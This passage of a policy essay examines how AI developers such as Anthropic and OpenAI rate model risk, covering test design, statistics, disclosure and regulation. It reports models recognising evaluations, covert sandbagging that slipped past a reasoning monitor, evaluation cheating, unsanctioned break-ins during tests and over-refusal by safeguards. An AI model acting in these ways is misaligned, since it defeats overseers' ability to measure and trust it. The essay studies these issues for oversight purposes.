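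A rating system also needs a rule for which internal models count. A company saves many versions during training, and one that ran for an afternoon on an isolated computer should not set the rating for everything. Anthropic decides by comparing risks, but it has changed which models it compares against. GovAI recorded that version 3.0 of the policy covered internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.4 compares internal models with the models in an earlier Risk Report, which can themselves be internal.

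The newer wording avoids repeating an old analysis, but it can also allow a model to go unreported. Suppose Anthropic develops a Model 3 that is exactly as risky as Model 2 and riskier than any model on sale. The February wording would require the next Risk Report to cover Model 3. The July wording, read literally, would not, because an earlier report has already covered a model with the same risk. Anthropic could still include Model 3 voluntarily.

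Version 3.4 also requires coverage of internal models only for misalignment and automated research, not for chemical or biological weapons. Leaving out weapons makes sense if only trusted employees can use the internal models, but less sense if thousands of contractors can.

### One model, several sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a simpler case in one respect. They are the same model, so nobody has to decide which is more capable.

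The version the developer tests still matters. Anthropic generally tests Mythos 5.1 to learn what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public will experience. For some of the biology tests, it used an earlier version trained without the usual refusals, because a model that declines to answer can look less capable than it is.

Testing only the public version could also mean rating the wrong model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, when the filters on the earlier Fable 5 flagged a request about biology or hacking, the system could refuse it or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A test of Fable 5 on dangerous biology might therefore have measured Opus 4.8 instead.

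For a risk rating, however, the two versions have to be treated separately because they reach different people. Anthropic first gave access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted life scientists, and planned a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. The model also powers Claude Security, a product that looks for weaknesses in software and suggests repairs. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, and so can benefit from the model's hacking skills without direct access to it.

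Either version could be riskier. In another invented example, the public makes 100,000 harmful attempts a year, the filters miss 1 in 1,000, and the model succeeds in 60% of the attempts that get through, which gives 60 successes. Vetted users have no filter in this field, but they make only 50 harmful attempts, perhaps because someone lied in an application or stole an account. At the same 60% rate, that gives 30 successes. If the vetting let in twice as many harmful attempts, both versions would have 60 successes. The rating of the vetted version therefore depends almost entirely on who gets in, which no test of the model can measure.

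Anthropic rates the risk that the model helps someone make a known weapon as low but not negligible, with a single rating for both versions. It cites both the public filters and the access controls for exempt users as reasons. The rating may well be right for both versions, but readers can't tell which one the company considers riskier, or whether the rating would change if it let more people into the vetted group. Giving each version its own rating would add one line to the system card.

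### Letting the riskiest combination decide

The last of the four rules starts from what could go wrong, and asks which arrangement makes it most likely. For misuse, the developer would compare combinations by estimating:

expected harm = harmful attempts × share the safeguards miss × success rate × harm per success

For misalignment, the number of malicious users matters less than what each model can access, such as production code or the training data for its successors, and how closely people monitor it.

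This rule identifies Model C, which a capability ranking would miss. It also covers internal models and looser versions of public ones without special provisions. In the best recent example, which Anthropic missed, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with its models to help train them. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access, and that outside vendors had vetted them, often without checks capable of stopping someone with bad intentions. Anthropic protected the same models elsewhere, so the danger came from the missing filters combined with the size and vetting of the group.

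Anthropic later reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, and it thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It still concluded that it should have rated its risk in February as "low" rather than "very low". Anthropic would not have found the problem by following any rule based on the most capable model.

But the riskiest-combination rule might not have found it either. Anthropic admitted that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. A developer can only compare the combinations it knows about, and some exist by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than the company intends.

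The estimates are another weakness. A developer can measure how often a model succeeds at a task, but it has to guess how many people will try to misuse the model and how often they will get past the filters. A company that wants a good rating could pick optimistic numbers. It would be harder for the company to misrepresent which of its models is strongest.

The number of combinations is manageable. A company with five models, three sets of safeguards and four groups of users has at most 60. It can cross out any combination that is no more capable than another on the list, at least as well protected, and open to no more people. Model C would stay on the list alongside B because, although it is weaker, it is less well protected. A version of C with B's safeguards and no more users than B would come off. The company then has to estimate the risk only for the combinations that remain, and rough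 estimates are often enough. In the B and C example, it could be wrong about C's safeguards by a factor of ten and still rank the two models correctly.

Capability ratings and risk ratings need different rules. The most capable model in each field should set the capability rating, and internal models should count once staff rely on them. The riskiest combination should set the risk rating, and the developer should publish the list of combinations it compared. With such a list, an outsider who knew that contractors used Anthropic's models could have noticed in February that it left them out.

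### Models "similarly safe or safer"

Crossing out a combination because another is at least as dangerous saves work. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows something similar. Under its safety and security chapter, developers that have signed the code face fewer requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed.

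*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku model together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to the two smaller models, it has very little left to do for them and can put most of its effort into the model where new dangers are most likely to appear.

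Exemptions can spare a developer considerable work. The code normally requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model, but a developer can claim an exemption if its model is similarly safe, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the developer may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report.

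To claim the exemption from outside evaluation, the developer has to show that its model is similar to one it has already shown to comply with the code, partly through comparable benchmark results. Similar protections matter as much as similar scores. Model C would easily pass if only its capabilities were compared with Model B's, since it succeeds a third as often, but its safeguards miss 50 times as many attempts. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would get the same scores on any test run without filters, although one is open to everyone and the other only to people Anthropic has vetted.

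A developer could misuse the allowance by choosing benchmarks that don't distinguish between its models. Anthropic's recent models have passed the best human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research. Two models that score near the maximum on such a test look equally capable even if one is much better at the real work. A broad index can also hide a difference. A developer in Anthropic's position could call Model 2 and Mythos 5 comparable because Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on the index, well within the error, even though it scored 12.5 points higher on the research test. Developers should therefore have to use the benchmarks most relevant to each danger, and not count near-maximum scores on a test as evidence that two models are similar.

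Small differences can also add up. Suppose a developer releases six models, each 1.5 points stronger than the one before, and compares each only with its predecessor. Every difference looks harmless, but the sixth model is 9 points stronger than the last fully assessed model. To prevent this, the developer should compare every new model with the last one that was fully assessed.

The allowance also makes several ratings depend on one. If an incident shows that the original assessment of Opus was wrong, the developer loses its reason for believing that Sonnet and Haiku are safe, even though neither did anything unexpected. The developer should record which models rely on which assessment, so that it knows which ratings to reopen.

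## Rating a model from test results

Once a developer has defined its levels and chosen which model to rate, it turns test results into a rating in six steps: state the threat, choose tests, draw out the model's full ability, compare the results with the threshold, add a margin for error, and have someone decide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives enough detail about biology for readers to follow each step. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 as a stronger successor to GPT-5.6 Sol.

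### From a threat to a level

OpenAI's High level in biology is based on the threat of a novice making a known weapon with a model's help. OpenAI hypothesizes that a lack of laboratory skill is the main thing stopping such people, especially the unwritten know-how that scientists pick up through practice. The rest of the rating depends on this hypothesis, because if novices instead fail because they can't get the materials, a model could pass every laboratory test without making an attack much more likely.

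The developer then chooses tests that fit the threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common approaches in a report on its practices, *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The simplest is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has a skill that experts think attackers lack. A threat simulation asks novices to carry out a safe imitation of the attack, with and without the model, and measures how much the model helps. Simulations give the most direct evidence, but they need many people and a lot of time. For Astra, OpenAI ran four bottleneck tests and also drew on earlier laboratory studies and outside testing.

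A low score is informative only if the model answered as well as it could. Because Astra refuses some questions about dangerous biology, OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct answers. This provides a margin for error, because the model might have answered some of those questions incorrectly.

| Test | Threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
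|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The thresholds are based on how human experts scored. Three are roughly the score of a scientist in the top fifth, and the 80% threshold is the score that the experts' most common answers received.

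The result of the multiple-choice test depends on the margin. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Astra would have reached the threshold if it had correctly answered 10 of the 16 questions it refused. It seems likely that it could have, given how well it did on the rest. If a rater left out the refused questions, as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does in its own tests, the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%.

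Astra therefore passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High, though it noted that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. No formula turns that result into a level, so somebody has to make a judgement. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the people who assess a model and those who develop it. It would also help to write down in advance how many tests a model has to pass, because people can easily find reasons to discount an inconvenient result once a release date is near.

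### Showing that a level is reached, and ruling it out

A developer can show that a model has a capability with a handful of successes. A model that breaks into a well-protected browser without help has the capability, even if it failed many times before. Ruling a capability out is much harder, because the developer has to make a claim about every prompt, tool and budget someone might later try. OpenAI accepts that its tests give only a lower bound on what Astra can do, and that fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more capabilities.

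Developers usually rule out a level by showing that the model lacks a skill the threat requires. OpenAI did this for the Critical level in biology, which covers helping an expert design a dangerous new threat. Astra fell short on all four tests of biological design. Its best version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75 at predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of other mammals, and 0.528 against 0.600 at predicting whether altered viral shells would package properly.

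This supports OpenAI's conclusion that Astra isn't Critical in biology, but the thresholds are weak. OpenAI calls them preliminary, admits three were difficult to set, and based those three partly on a survey of 14 experts. For the High rating, it could compare Astra with scientists who had taken the same tests, but nobody knows what score on the coronavirus test would mean that a model could help design a pandemic.

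### What a run of clean trials supports

Some ratings depend on how often a model does something, such as attacking a target it was told to leave alone. Suppose that it does this with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

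The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of a clean run would have been less than 5%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures a day this still allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 35,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 15 |

Sixty clean trials support a failure rate below 5%, and 300 support one below 1%. These bounds come from the shortcut 3/*n*, which is too high for very small *n* (for 7 trials it gives 43%). A rater can't explain away one failure and count the remaining trials as a clean run. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

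The bound applies only to situations like those in the test, so running one scenario 300 times reveals little about a different one. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI includes in the system card, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it could apparently reach outside targets. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the institute recorded this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. Someone who tested only the stricter wording would have reported a rate 30 times lower.

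The bound also fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises half of all tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 150 of 300 clean trials show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the bound for real use doubles to 2%. If it recognises every test, even 300,000 clean trials would support no bound, and the rater rarely knows which case applies.

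Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra never falsified data in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm this would do. By the formula, that puts the rate below 0.015%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest setting. Apollo, which also had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

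A rater can partly correct for this by leaving out the trials in which the model mentions a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, but after OpenAI removed such cases for both models, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is reassuring, but the correction removes only the cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

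METR (2026) anticipated this difficulty in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and warned that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra is a later model, and in one test it never attacked decoy systems, while Sol did so in 55% of runs. Astra may simply be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but the decoy test alone can't establish this.

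A model could also recognise a capability test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught almost all of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to. But the result does make Astra's low scores less trustworthy than its high ones, because sandbagging can only lower a score.

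### Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Before it knew whether Astra had reached that level, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

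On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra did meet the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in any field. The evidence came from several kinds of test:

- **Known flaws.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome. OpenAI thought contamination might have inflated this score, because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one that it remembered.
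- **Recent flaws.** OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol, and found two unknown flaws along the way.
- **Real software.** OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to give it any ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.
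- **Outside tests.** Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with Sol's 34. But it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's last finding appears to conflict with the rating. Perhaps Irregular defined "hardened" more strictly, or Astra did better in OpenAI's tests because it could run up to 64 copies of itself at once. In any case, the failures don't cancel out the successes. Seven unsolved challenges are compatible with a success rate as high as 35% on challenges of that kind, and the break-in to the official browser shows that Astra can defeat at least one well-protected product.

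The word "many" in the threshold is harder to satisfy. OpenAI's experts reported success against one browser and one operating system, but outsiders can't check how well protected these were because OpenAI withheld their names until the makers could repair them. Irregular also reported previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, though not in fully hardened targets. There is strong evidence that Astra can break into some well-defended systems by itself, but less that it can break into many. Still, it would be odd to wait for more victims, and OpenAI was right to choose the stricter level when in doubt.

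OpenAI then limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with plans to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code showing that a flaw can be exploited, compared with 92% for the Daybreak Blue version. OpenAI published its benchmark results for the Daybreak Blue version, which is the right choice for a capability rating.

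The safeguards also affect ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they may mistake legitimate work for misuse, even if it has nothing to do with cybersecurity. ChatGPT users can sometimes review the flagged action and continue, but the task stops for customers who reach the model through their own software.

### Precaution and publicity

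OpenAI's announcement of 7 August was effectively a precautionary rating, though OpenAI didn't call it that. A developer gives such a rating when its tests can't rule out that a model has reached a level, without claiming that it has. OpenAI had done this before. In June 2025 it began strengthening its safeguards as its models approached High in biology, and that summer it treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as possibly having dangerous biological capabilities. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

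The precautionary rating for cybersecurity lasted 25 days before OpenAI replaced it with a definite one. Astra's High rating in biology is still precautionary, more than a year after OpenAI first gave such a rating to ChatGPT Agent. The difference is probably that a developer can safely test an attack on software in a closed laboratory but can't ask a novice to build a real weapon. Precautionary ratings in biology may therefore last for years.

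Someone deciding whether to give a precautionary rating can compare the damage each possible mistake would do. If leaving off needed safeguards would do 50 times as much damage as adding unneeded ones, the precautionary rating is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has reached the level is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Unneeded safeguards still do some damage, such as blocking harmless requests. SecureBio found that Astra's protections refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1% with Sol's. In return, Astra refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66%.

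A sceptic could object that strict ratings also advertise the product, since a company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is telling customers that the model is very capable. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lends this some support, because its opening lists the perfect score on ExploitBench among the model's achievements and omits the system card's warning that the score may be inflated.

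But strict ratings have led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to keep many customers from using the capability it was supposedly advertising. If publicity were the main aim, OpenAI could have published the scores without the rating. It also published Irregular's finding that Astra had failed against fully hardened targets, which weakens both the advertisement and the case for the rating.

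The history of these ratings suggests that developers have more often erred toward too little caution. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, looks at the models released just before the first precautionary ratings in biology, including OpenAI's o3-pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 4. The developers claimed that these models lacked dangerous capabilities, but according to the post, they had certainly not shown this. If the post is right, developers began using precautionary ratings later than they should have.

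The publicity objection is still a good reason not to treat a strict rating as proof of capability. Buyers should look at the test results, and people worried about safety should look at which safeguards the rating led to. Sceptics are right to be suspicious of a strict rating that doesn't change how the company develops or sells the model.

### Several scores for one model

Even a single test can give very different scores. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR arrived at three:

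- 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if it left out the attempts in which the model cheated (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method, such as finding the hidden answer. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

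How a rater counts cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 30 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the rater excludes the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Excluding those attempts may well remove the hardest tasks. In Sol's case, it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

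METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to readings from a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots, which would be a reason to doubt the scale. METR instead looked at Sol's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and, on that basis, had not reached Critical in AI self-improvement.

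Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, differ for a simpler reason. Each run used a different harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse previous work. The run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

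The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning switched off. Many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score rather than the thirteen times implied by the mixed comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much Sol's score depended on the set-up.

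These scores answer different questions, so a rater shouldn't average them or simply choose one.

| Score | What a rater should do with it |
|---|---|
| Sol, 11.3 hours | Use it as a cautious estimate of what the model does within the rules, and give the interval |
| Sol, 71 hours | Report it, but don't base a rating on it, because the missing tasks make it too uncertain |
| Sol, over 270 hours | Don't treat it as a measurement. Use it as a warning that the test can't rule out a high level, and count the cheating as evidence about behaviour |
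| Astra, 62.7% | Use it to compare Astra with other models tested in the standard harness |
| Astra, 99.9% | Use it to judge what Astra can do with good tools, which is what matters for ruling out a level |

If every reasonable score falls on the same side of the threshold, the disagreement doesn't affect the rating. If the threshold lies between the scores, the rater needs other evidence or a precautionary rating. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the margin may have to be large. Two settings can triple a score, so a model that scores half the threshold in a poor set-up could exceed it in a better one.

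### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a level, but it can't rule out a higher one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and would have scored the same if it had been twice as capable.

Mistakes in a test can keep the highest achievable score below 100%, so a model's score can stop rising well before it reaches full marks. OpenAI stopped using one set of research questions after finding that some were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. It also improved the grading of a cybersecurity test whose public grader sometimes got the cause of a flaw wrong, which limited the scores models could reach.

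Developers usually replace saturated tests with harder ones. OpenAI retired both benchmarks it had used to assess High in cybersecurity, and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests for High. Replacing saturated tests is sensible, but it could lower a model's rating by accident. Astra passed three of the four biology tests, including the two that OpenAI may retire. Without those two, it would have passed one of two, and a rater might conclude that the evidence for High had weakened even though the model hadn't changed. The developer should keep counting a pass on a retired test as evidence that the model reached the level, unless it retired the test for being wrong.

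Saturation weakens a rating more when the rating depends on a model failing tests. In August 2026 Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Its models had beaten the best human scores on some automated research tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to show that the models were far from replacing researchers. It still had CoBench, on which Model 2 scored well below the level expected of a full replacement for its research staff. The rating was therefore defensible, but it relied on fewer tests and more judgement.

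When developers run out of tests, they tend to survey their staff instead, which has its own problems. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one in its February report, and warned from its own research that answers to such surveys are often poorly calibrated. METR still accepted the rating, partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use and nobody had reported that it had automated research in any important field. There is no such evidence for an internal model like Model 2, which the public has never used.

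Readers couldn't tell from the word "low" that Anthropic had become less confident, so a developer should publish its confidence alongside the level. If the next model also passes CoBench and Anthropic has no harder test ready, Anthropic will no longer be able to rule out the higher level from test results, and a precautionary rating would be safer.

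## Publishing a rating and having it reviewed

Readers who see only the word "low" can't tell how confident the developer is in the rating, which models it covers, how old the evidence was, or which safeguards have to work for the rating to hold. They need all of this information, and a developer could fit it into ten lines at the front of a system card or Risk Report.

### A template for a published rating

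The last column of the table fills in the ten lines for the misalignment rating in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

| Line | Reason for including it | Misalignment rating, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | People quote one model's rating for another | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 |
| Field | A model can be safe in one field and dangerous in the next | Misalignment in high-stakes settings |
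| Level | Readers need the scale as well as the word | Low, on a scale of risk left after safeguards |
| Date of the evidence | Models and safeguards change afterwards | 15 July 2026, plus some later incidents |
| Safeguards assumed | If one fails, the rating may fail too | Monitoring of internal use, isolated test environments, review of code changes, protection against theft |
| Confidence | Two "low" ratings can rest on very different evidence | No probability given, but Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low" |
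| What would change it | Outsiders can notice when the rating is out of date | Signs of hidden capabilities, of models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes, or of sudden changes with scale |
| Change from last time | The direction can matter more than the word | Tightened from "very low" in February |
| Who decided | Readers can judge the decision-makers' interests | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
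| Who reviewed | A second opinion is worth more if it is independent | Claude, in the report itself, and METR on 20 October |

In April 2026, Anthropic published part of such a form, a table summarising its alignment rating for Claude Mythos Preview. The table listed the current safeguards, Anthropic's hopes for improving them, and the level of risk compared with previous models.

The hardest line to fill in is the one stating what would change the rating. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. The August entry doesn't do this, because it comes from Anthropic's list of the assessment's limitations. Readers learn that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, but not how much more often would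 be enough to tighten the rating. A more useful entry would be, for example, "we will tighten this rating if our monitors miss more than 1 in 20 planted acts of sabotage", because outsiders could hold the company to it.

The safeguards line should list where each safeguard runs. If Anthropic had written this down, it might have noticed in February that its biological filters were off on the contractors' platforms.

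The August report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A model can find gaps in a long argument with little effort, but its approval is weak evidence, because a model hiding its misalignment would probably approve too. METR's review came 67 days after publication. Mowshowitz noted in his commentary that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an external review but had not. A developer should therefore list its reviewers by kind and give the date and version of the document each one read.

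### Publishing with each release or at intervals

A system card gives readers fresh evidence just as they start using the model. But its writers work towards a launch date, and a company that publishes only system cards never has to rate a model it keeps for itself.

Periodic reports deal better with misalignment than reports at release, since an internal model can do damage from the day staff start relying on it. METR, an outside evaluator, took the periodic approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not there were plans to release them. In its progress report that June, METR (2026) concluded that periodically assessing a whole company was a much more promising way to deal with misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its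 public release.

The drawback is that the evidence can be about seven months old by the time the next Risk Report appears, because reports can be six months apart and the company has 30 days to publish each one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training its internal Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Someone who looked up the August rating in November was therefore reading a rating made before Anthropic had trained two more models.

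The separate analyses that Anthropic promises between reports partly cover this gap. For an internal model, however, the 30-day period starts only when Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater.

Capability ratings belong with each release, because customers and safeguards depend on them straight away. Misalignment ratings belong in the interval report, and each system card should give the coverage date of the report it relies on. Readers can then be suitably careful when a new model's rating relies on an argument from two models ago.

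### Events after the coverage date

Anthropic published its August report on 14 August, using the full 30 days its policy allows after the coverage date of 15 July. On 30 July, after the coverage date but before publication, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

Anthropic took recent cybersecurity incidents into account when it tightened the rating, though on a strict reading of the coverage date it could have left the break-ins out. It would then have published "very low" two weeks after telling the public about them. The coverage date therefore worked as a minimum. Anthropic committed to include everything relevant up to 15 July and chose what to include after that.

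A long report needs a coverage date because nobody can write and check it while the evidence changes every day. But if the developer can choose which later events to include, it can report good news and leave out bad. It could remove most of this discretion by listing every significant event between the coverage date and publication, and stating whether each one affected the rating.

A coverage date also misleads readers about events that nobody has discovered yet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes a fourth break-in, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the February report. Anthropic didn't find the evidence until August, so it couldn't have counted the incident in February, but anyone reading the February report later would assume that it covered January.

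A coverage date is more accurately described as the last day the developer added what it knew. The developer should also reopen an old rating when it finds an old incident. Anthropic found this incident while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review produced evidence before the reviewers had written anything.

### How readers misread the labels

The contents of Anthropic's August report list misalignment in high-stakes settings as threat model 1, and the raised misalignment rating is about catastrophe. On the day the report was published, SiliconANGLE placed that rating under Threat Model 2, which it said "encompasses smaller hazards". It described Threat Model 1 as covering catastrophic harms, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Its readers could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had become a little more worried about minor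 problems.

The numbering may have caused the mistake, since threat model 1 is in chapter 2. The name had also changed since February, when Anthropic called threat model 1 "Sabotage". A reader comparing the two reports has to work out whether the risk went up or Anthropic was rating something broader under the same number.

Words for direction can also confuse readers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for cybersecurity specialists, describes two of the four threats as moving "up in severity", then calls one of those moves a "downgrade". Both expressions describe a change towards more caution. The author clearly understood the change, but someone skimming the post might misread it.

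Summaries can also add their own reasons for a developer's decision. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, attributed Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's report at length, could only suggest possible reasons, including that the model might be specialised for internal work.

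Developers can reduce misreadings by not numbering the threats they rate and by writing a headline that journalists can copy accurately. For the August rating, the headline could have been: "We think our models are more likely than we thought in February to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against our intentions. We have raised our rating of this risk from very low to low."

### What the law requires

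California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring the template. A large developer has to publish its safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outsiders took part. If it redacts anything, it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it. The law also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but it does not require an independent audit.

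Under the law, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, but doesn't have to publish them. Californian officials might therefore learn about a model, such as Model 2, that its developer never mentions in public.

A company also has some choice over which document the law makes it follow. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that this framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility and had argued for a stronger version of the law than the one that passed. The compliance framework is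 the better starting point for a reader who wants to know what Anthropic can be penalised for breaking.

New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian law closely on publication, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice requires more detail, but most of it goes to the regulator. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the code gives the European Commission's AI Office a model report containing its risk assessment and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months. The public gets at most a summary. Of these rules, the code's requirement for outside evaluation is the closest to an audit, though it exempts "similarly safe or safer" models.

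### METR's reviews of Anthropic's ratings

Most outside checking of Anthropic's ratings has therefore been voluntary, and METR has done much of it.

| METR's review | Rating it reviewed | What METR worked from | Did it agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
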